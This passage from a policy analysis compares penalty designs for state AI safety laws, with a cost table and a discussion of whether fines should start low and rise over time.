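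A ban on sales doesn't extend to other states as a test does. California has about 12% of the US population. If a week's delay everywhere would cost a developer $24 million, and all its sales were domestic and proportional to population, a suspension in California alone would cost it less than $3 million a week. The suspension would have to last about three and a half weeks to cost the developer $10 million. A developer might also leave a smaller state, whose residents would lose the product but still be exposed to attacks by people using it elsewhere. A wrongful suspension can also keep a useful model from everyone in the state.

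### How the designs compare

The table shows the expected cost to the developer in the example if the violation is its first, every state counted has adopted the design, and the states act independently. The developer skips the test whenever that cost is below $10 million.

| Design | One state | Three states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million, with a full credit | $10 million | $17.5 million | Just under $20 million |
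| 3% of revenue, developer earning $10 billion | $150 million | $450 million | $1.5 billion |
| 3% of revenue, developer earning $500 million | $7.5 million | $22.5 million | $75 million |
| Twice the gain | $10 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| $1 million a day for 20 days | $10 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| $1 million, doubling for repeat violations | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $5 million |
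| $1 million, after a 2.6% inflation adjustment | $0.51 million | $1.54 million | $5.1 million |
| $20 million divided by the number of states | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million, once ten states have laws | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| Compact with one joint $20 million penalty | Not available | $10 million | $10 million |
| Federal minimum of $20 million | $10 million | $30 million | $100 million |
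| Court order to run the test, no penalty | $5 million | $8.75 million | Just under $10 million |
| Audits that raise detection, $1 million maximum | $0.9 million | $2.7 million | $9 million |

Adding a full credit to the gain-based or daily penalty would give the same results as the first row. The step-down design's figures vary least, but only because the table assumes every state with a law enforces it.

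### Should penalties start low?

The strongest argument for low penalties is that the rules are new. No court has said what counts as one violation, and OpenAI has called part of its framework "ambiguous". A large penalty for breaking an unclear promise could punish a developer that acted in good faith, or lead others to promise less. Regulators also need developers to report incidents while everyone learns which ones matter.

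Low penalties can also make a law easier to pass, and a modest law does more than a strict bill that fails. New York's governor pressed for lower amounts before signing the RAISE Act, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest". When Illinois's governor signed SB 315, Attorney General Kwame Raoul acknowledged that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but described it as "a beginning step", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

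A high maximum lets a court match the penalty to the violation. The court can still impose only $20,000 for a late document under a $20 million maximum, while a $1 million maximum would prevent it from imposing $20 million for a concealed danger. Minor violations could still be punished too harshly, because most cases settle and an attorney general can use the maximum as a threat. A legislature can address that more directly by giving developers time to correct paperwork errors, or by reserving the high maximum for knowing violations and broken safety commitments.

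Initial penalties can also stay in place for a long time. Congress left OSHA's main penalties unchanged from 1970 to 1990, and the next increase took effect in 2016. South Carolina's 1991 maximums were still in force in 2022. In the running example, each skipped test costs society $10 million more than it saves the developer. If low penalties led a developer to skip the test for four models before the legislature revisited them, society would lose a net $40 million.

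A legislature that wants penalties to start low can schedule an increase in the original law. It could set a maximum of $1 million for the first two years and $20 million afterward, with a credit for penalties paid elsewhere. Developers would have time to learn the rules, and the maximum would rise unless lawmakers voted to keep it low.
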